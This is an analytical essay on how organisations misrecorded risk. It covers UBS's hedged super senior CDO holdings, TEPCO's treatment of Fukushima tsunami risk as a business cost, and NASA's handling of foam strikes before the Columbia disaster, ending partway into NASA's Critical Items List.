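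UBS published its account of the losses, the *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs*, on 18 April 2008. UBS (2010), a later report to shareholders, describes it as about 50 pages condensed from a document of about 700. The regulator published its summary in September 2008.

### From mortgages to super senior tranches

Many subprime borrowers had no regular income. The lenders had little reason to check them carefully because they could sell the loans on. The buyers securitized the loans, as Northern Rock did with its own, and sold the mortgage-backed securities in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses if homeowners stop paying, so its investors earn the highest interest. In a typical subprime deal, credit rating agencies gave roughly the top 80% their best grade, AAA.

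A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process. A bank collects tranches from near the bottom of many mortgage securities, often those with the much lower rating of BBB, and divides their payments into new tranches. The top one, usually 50% to 60% of the CDO, is called the super senior tranche. It ranks above other tranches already rated AAA, so investors considered it almost risk-free, and it paid very little interest.

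Suppose a CDO holds BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools, and each tranche absorbs the losses between 10% and 14% of its pool. The CDO's lower tranches make up 40% of it and take the first losses. The super senior tranche makes up the other 60%.

| Loss in every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.6% | 40% | 0% |
| 12% | 50% | 17% |
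| 13% | 75% | 58% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, super senior investors lose everything, even though 86% of the money lent to homeowners comes back. They go from no loss to total loss while losses in the pools rise by only 2.4 percentage points. As with Northern Rock's funding markets, spreading the holding across 100 pools doesn't help if one shock, such as a national fall in house prices, damages them all.

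An AAA rating on a super senior tranche therefore couldn't mean the same as one on a government bond. The regulator found that UBS hadn't allowed for this difference before August 2007, and the rating agencies hadn't either.

### Ratings in place of analysis

UBS could have looked at the mortgages themselves. Euromoney's *Editors letter* lists the factors that the bank admitted in its Shareholder Report it had failed to weigh: borrowers' credit scores, how many borrowers were behind on payments, the year of the loans, whether another lender had first claim on the house, and house price trends. Some of these would have been hard to check because UBS's risk systems held too little information about when the lenders had made the loans.

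UBS relied on credit ratings. Its models used about five years of price history, a calm period when the prices of top-rated securities had hardly moved, which lowered the estimated value at risk (VaR). The bank treated its super senior holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the total, and they no longer appeared in important internal risk reports.

A stress test might have exposed the error, but UBS based its shocks on historical statistics too, and its staff rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The low VaR and the comfortable stress test results that executives saw therefore relied, in effect, on the same optimistic assumption.

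VaR is also a poor guide to assets that rarely trade. If nobody is buying or selling a security, its estimated price may stay the same for weeks, so the security will look stable in a model. VaR is usually calculated over a short period, so it is of little use for measuring a loss that builds up over months while the bank can't sell. The CDO desk, which created and held these securities, was convinced it could sell its $50 billion of super seniors at short notice or buy more protection. When the market collapsed, it could do neither on acceptable terms.

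UBS later admitted that its investment bank's dependence on VaR had proved "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the Shareholder Report. In 2010, UBS wrote that models built on five stable years had massively underestimated the risk and the size of the eventual losses. The regulator called it inexplicable that risk management and control had ignored how quickly a product can become hard to sell.

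### Protection of 2% to 4%, counted as full protection

UBS bought protection against losses on many of its super seniors. The largest group of these positions was called the Amplified Mortgage Portfolio, or AMPS. Salmon reproduces the key passages of the Shareholder Report in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The protection typically covered 2% to 4% of a position's face value, sometimes more, but "the desk considered the position as fully hedged". Past price movements had suggested that losses would never exceed that amount.

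A bank might hold a $1 billion position with protection that covers losses up to a fraction p of its value. If the value falls by a fraction x, the bank loses $1 billion × (x − p) when x is larger than p, and nothing otherwise.

| Fall in value | Loss before protection | Bank's loss with 4% protection | Bank's loss with 2% protection | Exposure reported as "fully hedged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
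| 5% | $50 million | $10 million | $30 million | $0 |
| 20% | $200 million | $160 million | $180 million | $0 |
| 40% | $400 million | $360 million | $380 million | $0 |

The bottom row is close to what happened. UBS's write-downs on super seniors came to about 43% of the $50 billion it held before the crisis.

Netting means subtracting a hedge from the position it protects, and banks have good reasons to do it. If UBS had bought protection for the full $1 billion from a firm that was certain to pay, it could fairly have reported zero exposure. With 2% protection, it should have reported a net exposure of $980 million. UBS's senior managers saw only net figures for subprime holdings, and those figures left out any position that counted as hedged, however little of it the hedge covered.

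Later calculations were unlikely to reveal the mistake. UBS had used the calm price history to decide that 2% was enough. According to Euromoney, it then left the positions out of its VaR and stress tests because they were hedged. UBS therefore assumed that the hedges were adequate when it should have tested them.

By the end of 2007, much of the AMPS protection had run out. Super seniors caused half of UBS's $18.7 billion in write-downs that year, and AMPS positions accounted for about 63% of those super senior losses, or roughly $5.9 billion.

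UBS hedged other super seniors by insuring individual CDO tranches with monoline insurers, companies that specialize in guaranteeing bonds. But an insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is most likely to fail when CDOs are losing value, which is when the bank needs it to pay. UBS relied mainly on its internal ratings of these insurers and didn't account for this connection. It also held some super seniors that it hadn't yet hedged.

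Netting made keeping a super senior tranche look safer than preparing one for sale. While the desk gathered securities for a new CDO, it held them unhedged in what it called a warehouse. Once the CDO was complete, the desk kept the super senior tranche and hedged it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the people in charge believed this improved the bank's risk position. So each completed deal could lower the reported risk while leaving UBS with a security that few outside investors wanted.

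### Where the losses arose

The CDO desk caused about two-thirds of the 2007 write-downs. Three-quarters of its losses came from super seniors, and it also lost money on the securities in its warehouse, which suddenly became impossible to sell. UBS bought $20.8 billion of the $50 billion in super seniors from other parties. The regulator says the desk kept those from its own deals because their low interest made them hard to market, but Salmon points out that a bank merely stuck with unsold stock wouldn't have bought more.

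Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM) was an in-house hedge fund that UBS launched in 2006, partly for wealthy clients who wanted more risk. *great ubs mea culpa* (2008), a blog post about the Shareholder Report, puts DRCM's share of the losses at 15%. By June 2008, that share had grown to about 22%, and total losses had risen to $42.8 billion. DRCM held no significant super senior positions of the kind that hurt the CDO desk. It deliberately invested in lower-quality mortgage securities, so its losses are less surprising.

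Another 10% or so of the 2007 write-downs came from the unit that managed the bank's cash reserves. It had held a lot of Japanese government bonds, but UBS decided at the end of 2002 that these were too risky and cut back. The unit then built up a portfolio of asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans such as mortgages, car loans and credit card debt. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* gives its size as $25 billion to $30 billion, with 95% in American assets and ratings of AAA or AA. The portfolio was supposed to be the bank's emergency reserve, and the unit assumed it could sell everything within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't, and UBS wrote down $1.99 billion.

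The remaining losses came from a few smaller desks in the investment bank. No manager had a concise overview of the bank's subprime holdings, and different units assessed the risk of the same securities differently. In August 2007, UBS had 173.8 billion francs of exposure to the American mortgage market and 66.1 billion francs of bets against it.

### What risk control challenged

UBS's managers repeatedly refused the investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and turned down some loans to heavily indebted companies. This caution is the best evidence that scoring the super seniors too low mattered, because it suggests that a realistic score would have changed what the bank did. A better score didn't require anyone to predict the crash. The 2% to 4% figure was a known feature of the bank's own trades, and subtracting it correctly would have left nearly the whole position in the reports.

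The summaries that reached senior managers left out the hedged positions entirely, so "absent" is arguably the better label there. But the omission began lower in the organization, where the positions' risk was scored at almost zero.

A limit based on VaR can't restrain a position whose VaR is close to zero. The CDO desk could have grown its super senior holdings from $5 billion to $50 billion without using any more of its limit. A ceiling on gross size, meaning face value before subtracting hedges, would have prevented that growth, but most of the bank's business lines had no such ceiling. Senior managers had discussed limits on the size of the balance sheet since 2005. A group risk committee rejected them in March 2007, and the bank introduced them only in the middle of that year.

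UBS says that, like many large banks, it considered limits on size a poor way to control investment risk. This is partly right, because a billion dollars of short-term government debt is much safer than a billion dollars of subprime loans, and a simple ceiling treats them alike. But a ceiling can still be useful, because it limits the damage when a bank misjudges which investments are safe.

The bank's approval process was weak too. UBS approved AMPS trades one at a time, and the process started only after the desk held the super seniors, so a reviewer who objected would have had to ask the desk to undo a finished deal. The regulator thinks reviewing the whole strategy as a new line of business might have led to a ceiling on its size. UBS was preparing such a review in mid-2007 when the market collapsed.

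According to Lanka Business Online, the Shareholder Report acknowledged that the market risk control team did not sufficiently "challenge" the CDO desk while the desk's subprime holdings were growing fast. Traders pressed the team for quick decisions and found its checks tedious, which may have encouraged the team to keep them brief.

UBS's own research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" and published material indicating that the market was getting worse. Their work would have justified a closer look at the super seniors, although it didn't warn about securities with AAA ratings, because the analysts didn't expect those to be affected.

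The closure of DRCM, which UBS announced in May 2007, was a more direct warning. The fund had to write down some of its securities because they were no longer easy to sell, and its hedges covered only part of the loss. The group risk committee, which had heard from internal auditors how suddenly AAA tranches could lose their cushion, asked whether the investment bank was exposed to similar risks, but the answer came after the crisis had begun.

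UBS's top executives learned the extent of the problem on 6 August 2007. Eight days later, the bank reported a quarterly profit of 5.6 billion francs and published its first warning about the crisis.

### Growth, cheap money and pay

The holdings grew out of a plan to catch up with competitors. When UBS created DRCM, it moved many of its bond specialists there. In the autumn of 2005, Huw Jenkins, the new head of the investment bank, commissioned a study that recommended expanding the bond business so that UBS could join the world's leading bond banks. The investment bank then enlarged its American mortgage business while DRCM was investing in the same market.

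Cheap funding made the plan easy to carry out. UBS could borrow at low rates because of its high credit rating, and it passed the money on to its trading desks on the same terms whatever they did with it. A desk could buy super seniors, pay for a little protection and keep the difference in interest as profit.

The difference was small, so the desk needed very large positions. If it earned 0.2% a year after costs, a $1 billion holding would bring in $2 million and a $50 billion holding $100 million. A 2% loss on the larger holding would cost $1 billion, or ten years of that income. The desk therefore had a reason to increase its holdings, and the bank wasn't limiting their size.

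Pay encouraged the same outcome, because traders earned bonuses on profits they recorded at the start of a trade, long before anyone knew whether the trade would hold its value. Euromoney considers pay the central problem and quotes the Shareholder Report's admission that bonuses took "no formal account" of the "quality or sustainability of those earnings".

The regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn higher bonuses. The desk added super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, and its managers considered asking for still higher limits, which is hard to explain unless they thought the positions were safe. The pay system may still have contributed, because people whose bonuses depend on a trade can have little reason to question a hedge they sincerely believe in.

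### How the bank's account differs from the regulator's

UBS and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission agree on the main causes of the bank's losses but judge some of them differently. UBS lists the lack of balance sheet limits as one cause. The Commission accepts that limits might have helped but regards the decision not to have them as legitimate business judgment.

UBS and its regulator also disagreed about the growth plan. In the Shareholder Report, UBS saw no "fundamental flaw in relation to its objectives" and mainly criticized how the bank had carried out the plan and how little its senior managers had questioned it. The regulator thought the goals themselves conflicted with the bank's limited appetite for risk, and that the pressure to catch up had created a climate in which things went wrong.

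The regulator says UBS's inquiry wasn't meant to establish the responsibility of individual managers. But Bart (2008), in *UBS Raps Banker for Woes*, thought the Shareholder Report put much of the blame on Jenkins, who had left the bank the previous October, and portrayed him as ineffectual and distracted. The regulator emphasized the combination of many weaknesses and allowed some role for bad luck, since closing DRCM absorbed senior managers' attention just when they could still have reduced the holdings.

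The regulator went further than the bank on the law, ruling that UBS's failure to assess or limit the risks of the super seniors and other mortgage holdings was a "grave omission" and violated the Swiss requirement of proper business conduct. It took no action against the executives still in office. It found some of the cash payments to departed managers "irritating", but UBS had owed them the money under their contracts.

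## When a safety hazard is recorded as a business cost, as at TEPCO

UBS scored a huge exposure at almost nothing, whereas TEPCO's nuclear division gave tsunamis the highest impact rating on its scale in October 2010. But the division measured that impact in lost output and extra costs, and in its deliberations it never considered a wave that would disable almost all the equipment at a plant. By then, some of the company's engineers had known for more than two years of a calculation in which a tsunami rose well above the ground on which four of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors stood.

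### From a government warning to a 15.7-metre wave

Units 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above the local reference sea level. The seawater pumps, which helped cool the reactors, stood at 4 metres. When TEPCO designed the plant in the 1960s, it assumed tsunamis would reach at most about 3.1 metres, the level one from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960.

In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. TEPCO applied it, raised its design height to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, and lifted some pumps by 20 centimetres. The method assumed that no large tsunami would start in the ocean trench off Fukushima, because there was no record of one.

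The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion contradicted that assumption in July 2002. In a long-term evaluation, the headquarters concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso in the south, including off Fukushima. But it supplied no wave-source model for that area, the description of seabed movement that engineers need to calculate a wave's height, and TEPCO kept its design height.

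In 2006, new government guidelines led the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), to order a recheck of existing plants, which had to cover tsunamis that were extremely rare but still reasonable to assume. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama uses testimony and documents that became public in trials from 2017 onwards to reconstruct what followed. By about December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineering group had decided that the recheck should adopt the government's evaluation.

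In the spring of 2008 a contractor, Tokyo Electric Power Services, calculated how high a tsunami could reach at the plant. It took the wave-source model of an earlier earthquake off Sanriku and moved it south to the trench off Fukushima. The calculated water level was 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the intakes and up to 15.7 metres on the south side of the site, which is 5.7 metres above the ground there.

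TEPCO also had reason to know what such a flood would do. In 2006 it sent observers to a study group, run by NISA and another government body, that considered a flood one metre above ground level that never receded. In that scenario, many of the electrical and motor-driven systems would stop working. TEPCO objects that the group ignored how likely such a flood was. That's true, but impact and likelihood are separate scores on a risk map, and the study helped with scoring impact.

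### The meeting of 31 July 2008

On 10 June 2008, the civil engineers took the calculation to Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, and Masao Yoshida, their department head. The meeting ended with a request for more work on the hazard and on ways to reduce the wave.

On 31 July they returned with a rough plan for an offshore breakwater. It would take about four years to build and cost several tens of billions of yen, but would lower the water at the pumps by only one or two metres. A longer breakwater would do more to protect the higher ground, and a sea wall several metres high could deal with the rest. However, the breakwater might reflect a larger wave towards neighbouring communities.

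Muto decided to ask the JSCE to study how to treat earthquakes in the trench, and to leave the design height unchanged until it answered. He and Yoshida judged that the existing method was conservative enough to keep the plant safe in the meantime. TEPCO maintains that it would have built defences against whatever height the study produced.

Makoto Takao, a manager in the civil engineering group, later told a court that he "lost heart" at this outcome. His superior, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as "buying time". Their colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the JSCE to confirm that a sizeable tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical evidence against the government's evaluation.

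Some of the managers' caution was reasonable, because a breakwater that sends a wave into a town is a bad control and a project of that size deserves a second opinion. The delay is harder to defend. TEPCO did not formally request the research from the JSCE until June 2009, and the work was to run through the 2011 financial year. In the meantime, the plant's safety depended on the assumption that TEPCO had asked the JSCE to check.

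### The team that engineers proposed in 2009

The civil engineers knew about waves and seawalls but little about reactors. In the summer of 2009 they proposed a team drawn from several groups, led by somebody who understood the safety of the whole plant. Sakai raised the idea with the manager responsible for making equipment earthquake-resistant, who asked whether he could really give busy manufacturers a problem with "an undetermined tsunami water level". Sakai conceded the point, and the company didn't adopt the proposal.

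The 2008 decision had created a deadlock because other engineers wouldn't design defences without a water level, and the civil engineers couldn't set one until the JSCE reported. TEPCO didn't form a working group on tsunami measures until August 2010, seven months before the disaster, after the person coordinating the issue grew worried about further delay.

Some defences hardly depend on the tsunami's exact height. Engineers can make doors and battery rooms watertight, put spare power supplies on higher ground, and train staff to connect portable ones. Okuyama puts the cost of such measures at tens of millions to billions of yen. Another company waterproofed doors at its Tokai plant during the same period.

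The yearly chance that flooding damages a reactor core is q × r, where q is the yearly chance of a wave above the site and r is the chance that such a wave damages a core. Okuyama thinks TEPCO's engineers may have known by the end of 2010 of an estimate that put q slightly below 1 in 10,000. Without special defences r was close to 1, so the yearly chance of core damage was also about 1 in 10,000. If cheap measures had cut r to 1 in 10, that chance would have fallen to about 1 in 100,000, without anyone having to settle whether the right height was 12 metres or 15.

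### Who was worried

In *Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast*, Okuyama (2024) found that more senior staff at TEPCO were less concerned about tsunamis in 2008 and 2009. The most junior employee he studied was the most worried. He attributed the pattern to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and to several biases, including a preference for the status quo.

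Expertise may explain much of it too. The worried employees were tsunami specialists, while the managers above them mostly knew reactors, and there are too few people here to tell whether rank or expertise mattered more. Yoshida told government investigators he was "almost an amateur" on tsunamis. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure had made him uncomfortable and that defences against a tsunami that high seemed unrealistic. He admitted he had no particular scientific grounds for setting aside the engineers' judgement.

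A record from the time supports the engineers' testimony, which matters because people who testify after a disaster may remember their doubts as stronger than they were. It shows that on 23 July 2008, eight days before Muto's decision, Takao told other nuclear operators that TEPCO was preparing internally on the assumption that it should take the government's evaluation into account.

The engineers also had trouble reaching the decision-makers. They seem to have had only two chances to discuss tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so that they could meet managers in the smoking room.

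### A risk system built around management goals

TEPCO set up its company-wide Risk Management Committee in July 2004, after a scandal over falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. The committee's first job was to limit the damage from legal or ethical violations and from accidents that caused injuries. The company later extended the system to risks in normal times, partly because a 2006 law required companies to have internal controls.

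In June 2007 the nuclear division created its own Nuclear Risk Management Meeting. The deputy chief nuclear officer, the post Muto held a year later, was responsible for it. TEPCO lists three groups of risk that the division's units had to identify:

- loss of public trust, for example through breaking the law
- lower utilization of the nuclear plants, through equipment failure, human error, natural disasters or injuries
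- trouble in the nuclear fuel business, such as the shutdown of a reprocessing plant.

Natural disasters therefore came under lost output. None of the three headings was a release of radiation.

TEPCO explains that its business-risk system took nuclear safety as given, and that each department secured safety through its daily work. A company can reasonably track safety hazards and business risks in separate systems, but the safety system then has to include the hazard. From 2009, TEPCO's engineers designed against a tsunami of 6.1 metres. The company's published estimates of serious damage to the reactors' containment vessels, about 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years for each of Units 1 to 4, covered only accidents that began inside the plant, so they left out tsunamis. The estimated chance of a tsunami higher than the site was several thousand times greater.

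### The tsunami entry of October 2010

At its last meeting on the subject before the disaster, in October 2010, the nuclear division assessed two natural hazards.

| Scenario | Impact | Likelihood | Effects described |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake beyond the design limit | High | Medium | Long shutdowns at several plants and a tight power supply |
| A tsunami above the design height, or the sea drawing back before one | High | Low | A tight power supply, higher fuel costs and the cost of countermeasures |

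TEPCO's tsunami scenario mentions a dangerous wave, but the losses it describes come from a change in official standards and could occur even if no seawater reached the plant. TEPCO reasoned that if scientists confirmed new research on the Jogan tsunami of 869, the authorities might revise their standards. TEPCO would then need new equipment, its plants would generate less, and it would have to spend more on fuel.

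The entry seems to have combined the likelihood of a rare wave with the consequences of a new rule, so its two scores didn't describe the same event. A wave above the design height could plausibly be rated "low", the score the division kept for very exceptional events. A change of standard was much closer, because the government was preparing a second edition of its evaluation for the spring of 2011 and the JSCE was already studying the trench.

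The entry is better described as misclassified than as scored too low. Describing it as a flood that disables the reactors' cooling might not have changed either score. Impact was already at the top of a three-step scale, which gave an expensive sea wall and several ruined reactors the same rating. But the response would have changed, because someone reading about disabled cooling would ask how to keep the pumps and batteries working.

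Other TEPCO records failed differently. The design height of 6.1 metres rated the tsunami risk too low, if the government's evaluation should have been taken into account. In July 2008, engineers described the flood correctly and proposed defences, but no adequate control followed, so that risk was left unmitigated.

### How a precaution becomes the harm

TEPCO's units listed whatever could hamper business goals, which can include safety precautions. If one goal is to run the reactors for 80% of the year, building a sea wall hampers it because the work costs money and may require a shutdown. The wall, which would be the control in a safety entry, therefore becomes part of the damage in a business entry.

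A manager can reduce the business risk by postponing the work, questioning the research or persuading officials to word their findings cautiously. Each of these lowers the expected cost but leaves the plant just as exposed to the sea.

TEPCO acted similarly just before the disaster. In February 2011 Muto told Takao that the government's coming publication "may have a huge impact" and asked him to keep in close touch with NISA. On 3 March, TEPCO staff asked officials to change a draft that could suggest earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added a sentence about insufficient data. TEPCO maintains that it only wanted the text to reflect the state of knowledge, and the uncertainty was real. But Okuyama rightly objects that a company with so much at stake was lobbying in private over a scientific assessment.

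A definition of risk based on business goals can include accidents, since a meltdown also ruins a power company. TEPCO used this point to defend itself in its *Summary Attachment* (2012), issued with its main accident report, where it said it had never neglected safety for cost reasons because an unsafe plant would eventually hurt the business.

The argument works only if managers believe that an accident is possible. Let C be the cost of a fully effective precaution, p the chance of the accident without it, and L the resulting loss. A company that takes the precaution pays C, and one that doesn't has an expected loss of p × L. If its managers treat p as zero, C is the only loss they have to record. TEPCO's entries probably came from both a definition of risk based on business goals and a conviction that the plants were already safe.

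### When the rule is the risk

The nuclear division's risk table also included the scenario "incorporating severe accident measures into regulations". A severe accident is one that badly damages the reactor's fuel. Japanese power companies had prepared for such accidents voluntarily between 1994 and 2002, but the division recorded a legal duty to prepare as a risk.

TEPCO explains that the entry referred to badly made rules, which officials might enforce as a formality without improving safety. Such rules exist, and a company may sensibly plan for them, but the entry as TEPCO quotes it names the regulation itself, with no mention of its quality.

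The company's later account makes the explanation less convincing. TEPCO acknowledged in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that the power companies' federation, of which it was a member, had strongly opposed making these measures compulsory. The federation feared that new requirements would be out of proportion to their benefit and would help opponents who were suing to cancel a nuclear plant's permit.

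### TEPCO's defence of 2012

In its 2012 report, TEPCO called the 15.7-metre figure a trial calculation based on hypothetical conditions. The borrowed model came from a magnitude 8.3 earthquake in a different area, while the government's evaluation gave a magnitude of 8.2. According to the company, the employees involved considered the height unrealistic and saw no probability of it occurring. The testimony of Takao and Kaneto contradicts this, as do TEPCO's own estimates. A graph from the summer of 2008 showed a wave above 10 metres occurring about once in tens of thousands of years.

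TEPCO's claim that experts disagreed is better supported. The government's Central Disaster Prevention Council had left large earthquakes off Fukushima out of its planning. Of two specialists TEPCO consulted, one thought the recheck should include such earthquakes and the other called it a difficult question. But without an agreed wave-source model, the wave height was unknown, and that uncertainty was not evidence for the old figure. A member of the government's earthquake headquarters told TEPCO that it could ignore the evaluation only if it had positive evidence for doing so.

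TEPCO also points out that nobody had forecast the earthquake of 11 March 2011. It reached magnitude 9 because several sections of the fault moved together, and even the government's evaluation had treated them separately. TEPCO gives the height of the resulting tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi as 13.1 metres. This is a good answer to the claim that the engineers predicted the disaster, and a wall built for the wave they had estimated may or may not have stopped the real one. But it doesn't excuse the register, because flooding would disable a battery room whichever earthquake caused it.

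Japan's parliamentary commission rejected the defence and charged TEPCO with distorting risk management. Nuclear Engineering International quotes its finding of "a disregard for public safety", a criticism it made "across the board". *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations, concludes that they mostly agree about poor preparation and the lack of a safety culture, though TEPCO's report differs on some points. The two register entries support the narrower charge of distortion well, but they don't show that anyone knowingly traded lives for money.

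### The changed account of 2013

By March 2013 the government owned most of TEPCO's capital and the company had new leaders. Takafumi Anegawa, an engineer who had returned to the nuclear division after the accident, thought the 2012 report showed too little remorse and began work on a supplement. Corporate departments resisted because admitting mistakes could harm former executives who might be sued. TEPCO published the supplement anyway, as its reform plan.

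TEPCO wrote that its former nuclear managers had classified safety measures as "a management risk having an excessive cost burden", and that they hadn't seen a severe accident as a management risk. They gave priority to utilization, which took a large share of the budget. One proposal would have linked the power supplies of Units 1 to 4 with those of Units 5 and 6, so that one group could draw on the other. It ranked low on the risk-management list because the accident it guarded against seemed rare, and its supporters struggled to find money for it.

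The plan identifies four chances to act before the disaster: the government's 2002 evaluation, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2006 flooding study and the 2008 calculation. TEPCO conceded that waterproof battery rooms or backup power might have prevented the worst of the accident. Nine months earlier, the company had written that its employees could not possibly have imagined such a wave.

Modest precautions such as watertight doors looked expensive partly because TEPCO staff feared how people would react to them. Staff assumed that admitting the need for tsunami defences would amount to calling the plant unsafe. Local communities and regulators might then demand excessive measures or a long shutdown, which could cost far more than the precautions themselves.

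These admissions are credible because they could hurt the company in court, although the new leaders also had a reason to blame their predecessors. The plan is less frank about 2008 and 2009. It says TEPCO turned to the JSCE because it couldn't verify the calculation's technical validity, but omits that the company's own specialists had unsuccessfully recommended defences and then a joint team. Okuyama found those facts in the trial records. In a 2017 court filing, TEPCO still described its tsunami measures before the accident as "appropriate".

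## When a known danger is recorded and accepted, as at NASA

TEPCO's tsunami entry never described a flooded reactor, but NASA had a hazard report on debris hitting the space shuttle's heat shield. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 775 feet per second, breaking a panel on the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, heat entered through the broken panel and destroyed the shuttle. Foam had been coming off shuttle fuel tanks for almost 22 years by then.

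### A rule that every flight broke

The external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423 °F and liquid oxygen at −297 °F. Without insulation, ice would have built up on the outside and broken off during launch, so the manufacturer sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam and shaped thicker pieces by hand around some fittings. Two of these pieces, called the bipod ramps, covered fittings that joined the tank to the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew.

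Under NASA's design rules, "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone" of the tank, apart from normal wear caused by heating. NASA's engineers could therefore specify a very fragile heat shield, which had to survive impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-ounce weight after falling an inch.

Columbia's first flight, in 1981, broke both rules. Technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had expected so much debris. Debris hit the orbiter on every later flight too, leaving an average of 143 dents in the tiles.

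The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA and its contractors gradually came to see foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repair work between flights. Like TEPCO's managers, they treated a safety hazard as a cost. A safety problem calls for more than quick repairs; it requires a tank that keeps its foam or a wing that can survive being hit.

### The foam record, flight by flight

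NASA had a procedure for unexpected problems. Once managers declared one an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific part of the agency had to solve it, or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch.

| Flight | Foam lost | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 inches of the left bipod ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Patches up to 28 inches across, one reaching into the ramp | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes |
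| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 inches around the ramp | Called it an "accepted flight risk" in one office and not a safety issue in another |
| STS-87, November 1997 | Many small pieces from other parts of the tank | Tried fixes over nine flights, then declared the losses acceptable |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 × 5 × 12 inches of the ramp | Declared no anomaly and asked for a study |

After STS-7, managers reported the anomaly as resolved because technicians had repaired the heat shield. But the repairs did not change the next tank, which had the same kind of ramp, and none of the paperwork for the next launch mentioned correcting the cause.

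Foam shed during STS-50 caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. NASA's Integration Office, which dealt with problems involving several parts of the shuttle, covered it in Integration Hazard Report 37. The office noted that the damage was shallow, blamed poor venting of the foam, and accepted the risk two days before the next launch. The office in charge of the tank closed its own anomaly on the grounds that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". That contradicted the Integration Office's decision, which treated foam loss as a risk to be accepted.

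The procedure was also becoming looser. Earlier in 1992, NASA had for the first time launched a mission while the previous flight's foam anomaly was still open.

The foam from STS-112 gouged a hole three inches deep in the insulation on one of the booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier loss of bipod foam it knew about. Program managers refused and gave the tank office an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's final mission, STS-107, which delays had pushed back behind STS-113.

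At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank's manager argued that the ramp's design hadn't changed, that experienced people had built it, and that the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The board found that the design had changed, and noted that the statement about probability could equally mean the chance was just as high as before. The manager also argued that foam had never seriously damaged an orbiter in 112 flights, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

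The participants discussed Hazard Report 37 and agreed to call the foam an accepted risk, but nobody updated the report. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis after a design change but not after an anomaly. The documents for Columbia's readiness review don't mention the STS-112 foam, because the rules required a discussion of open anomalies but not of open actions.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that managers had declared anomalies. An engineer looking for a trend would therefore have found fewer strikes than had occurred.

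### The foam under NASA's definitions

NASA had written definitions for the labels it used:

- **In family:** a problem that NASA had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood".
- **Accepted risk:** a known and understood threat that NASA couldn't completely eliminate, arising from circumstances it considered "unlikely to reoccur".
- **No safety-of-flight issue:** a known and understood threat that didn't endanger the crew or vehicle.

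All three labels require understanding, and NASA didn't understand why the foam came off. Its engineers added vent holes because they thought trapped gas was pushing the foam off, but the board's experiments suggested other mechanisms might be involved. When investigators cut open ramps on unused tanks, they found hidden defects.

NASA also didn't know what a large piece of foam could do. Its foam tests on tiles had used pieces of up to three cubic inches, because engineers didn't believe anything larger could hit the orbiter. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times that size.

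There was also a substantial chance that foam would come off again. According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, the tank lost foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with clear enough pictures to tell. The left bipod ramp lost foam on 7 of 72 missions, or about 10%. NASA planned ten flights over the following 16 months. At 10% a flight, the chance of at least one more bipod loss was 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reviewers in October 2002 knew of only four bipod losses in about 110 flights, but even at that rate the chance was about 30%.

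The shuttle program's definition of "in family" also covered performance outside the limits, if the program had seen the problem before and specifically approved it. Managers could therefore make a problem "in family" by approving it, without understanding it any better.

Some foam records misclassified the danger as a turnaround issue. Hazard Report 37 is closer to a case of unmitigated risk, because NASA had identified the danger to the heat shield but never found an adequate control. The report also relied on the shallow damage from one flight, so it probably underestimated what a larger or less lucky strike could do.

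### What the Critical Items List left out

NASA's other main record was the Critical Items List. To compile it, engineers worked out how each component could fail and what the consequences would be. They rated a part Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 1R if the consequences were the same but the part had a backup.

By 2003, the list had 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 were in these two classes. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, allowing the shuttle to fly with parts that engineers couldn't redesign or replace. More than 36% of the waivers, or over 1,160, had gone ten years without a review.

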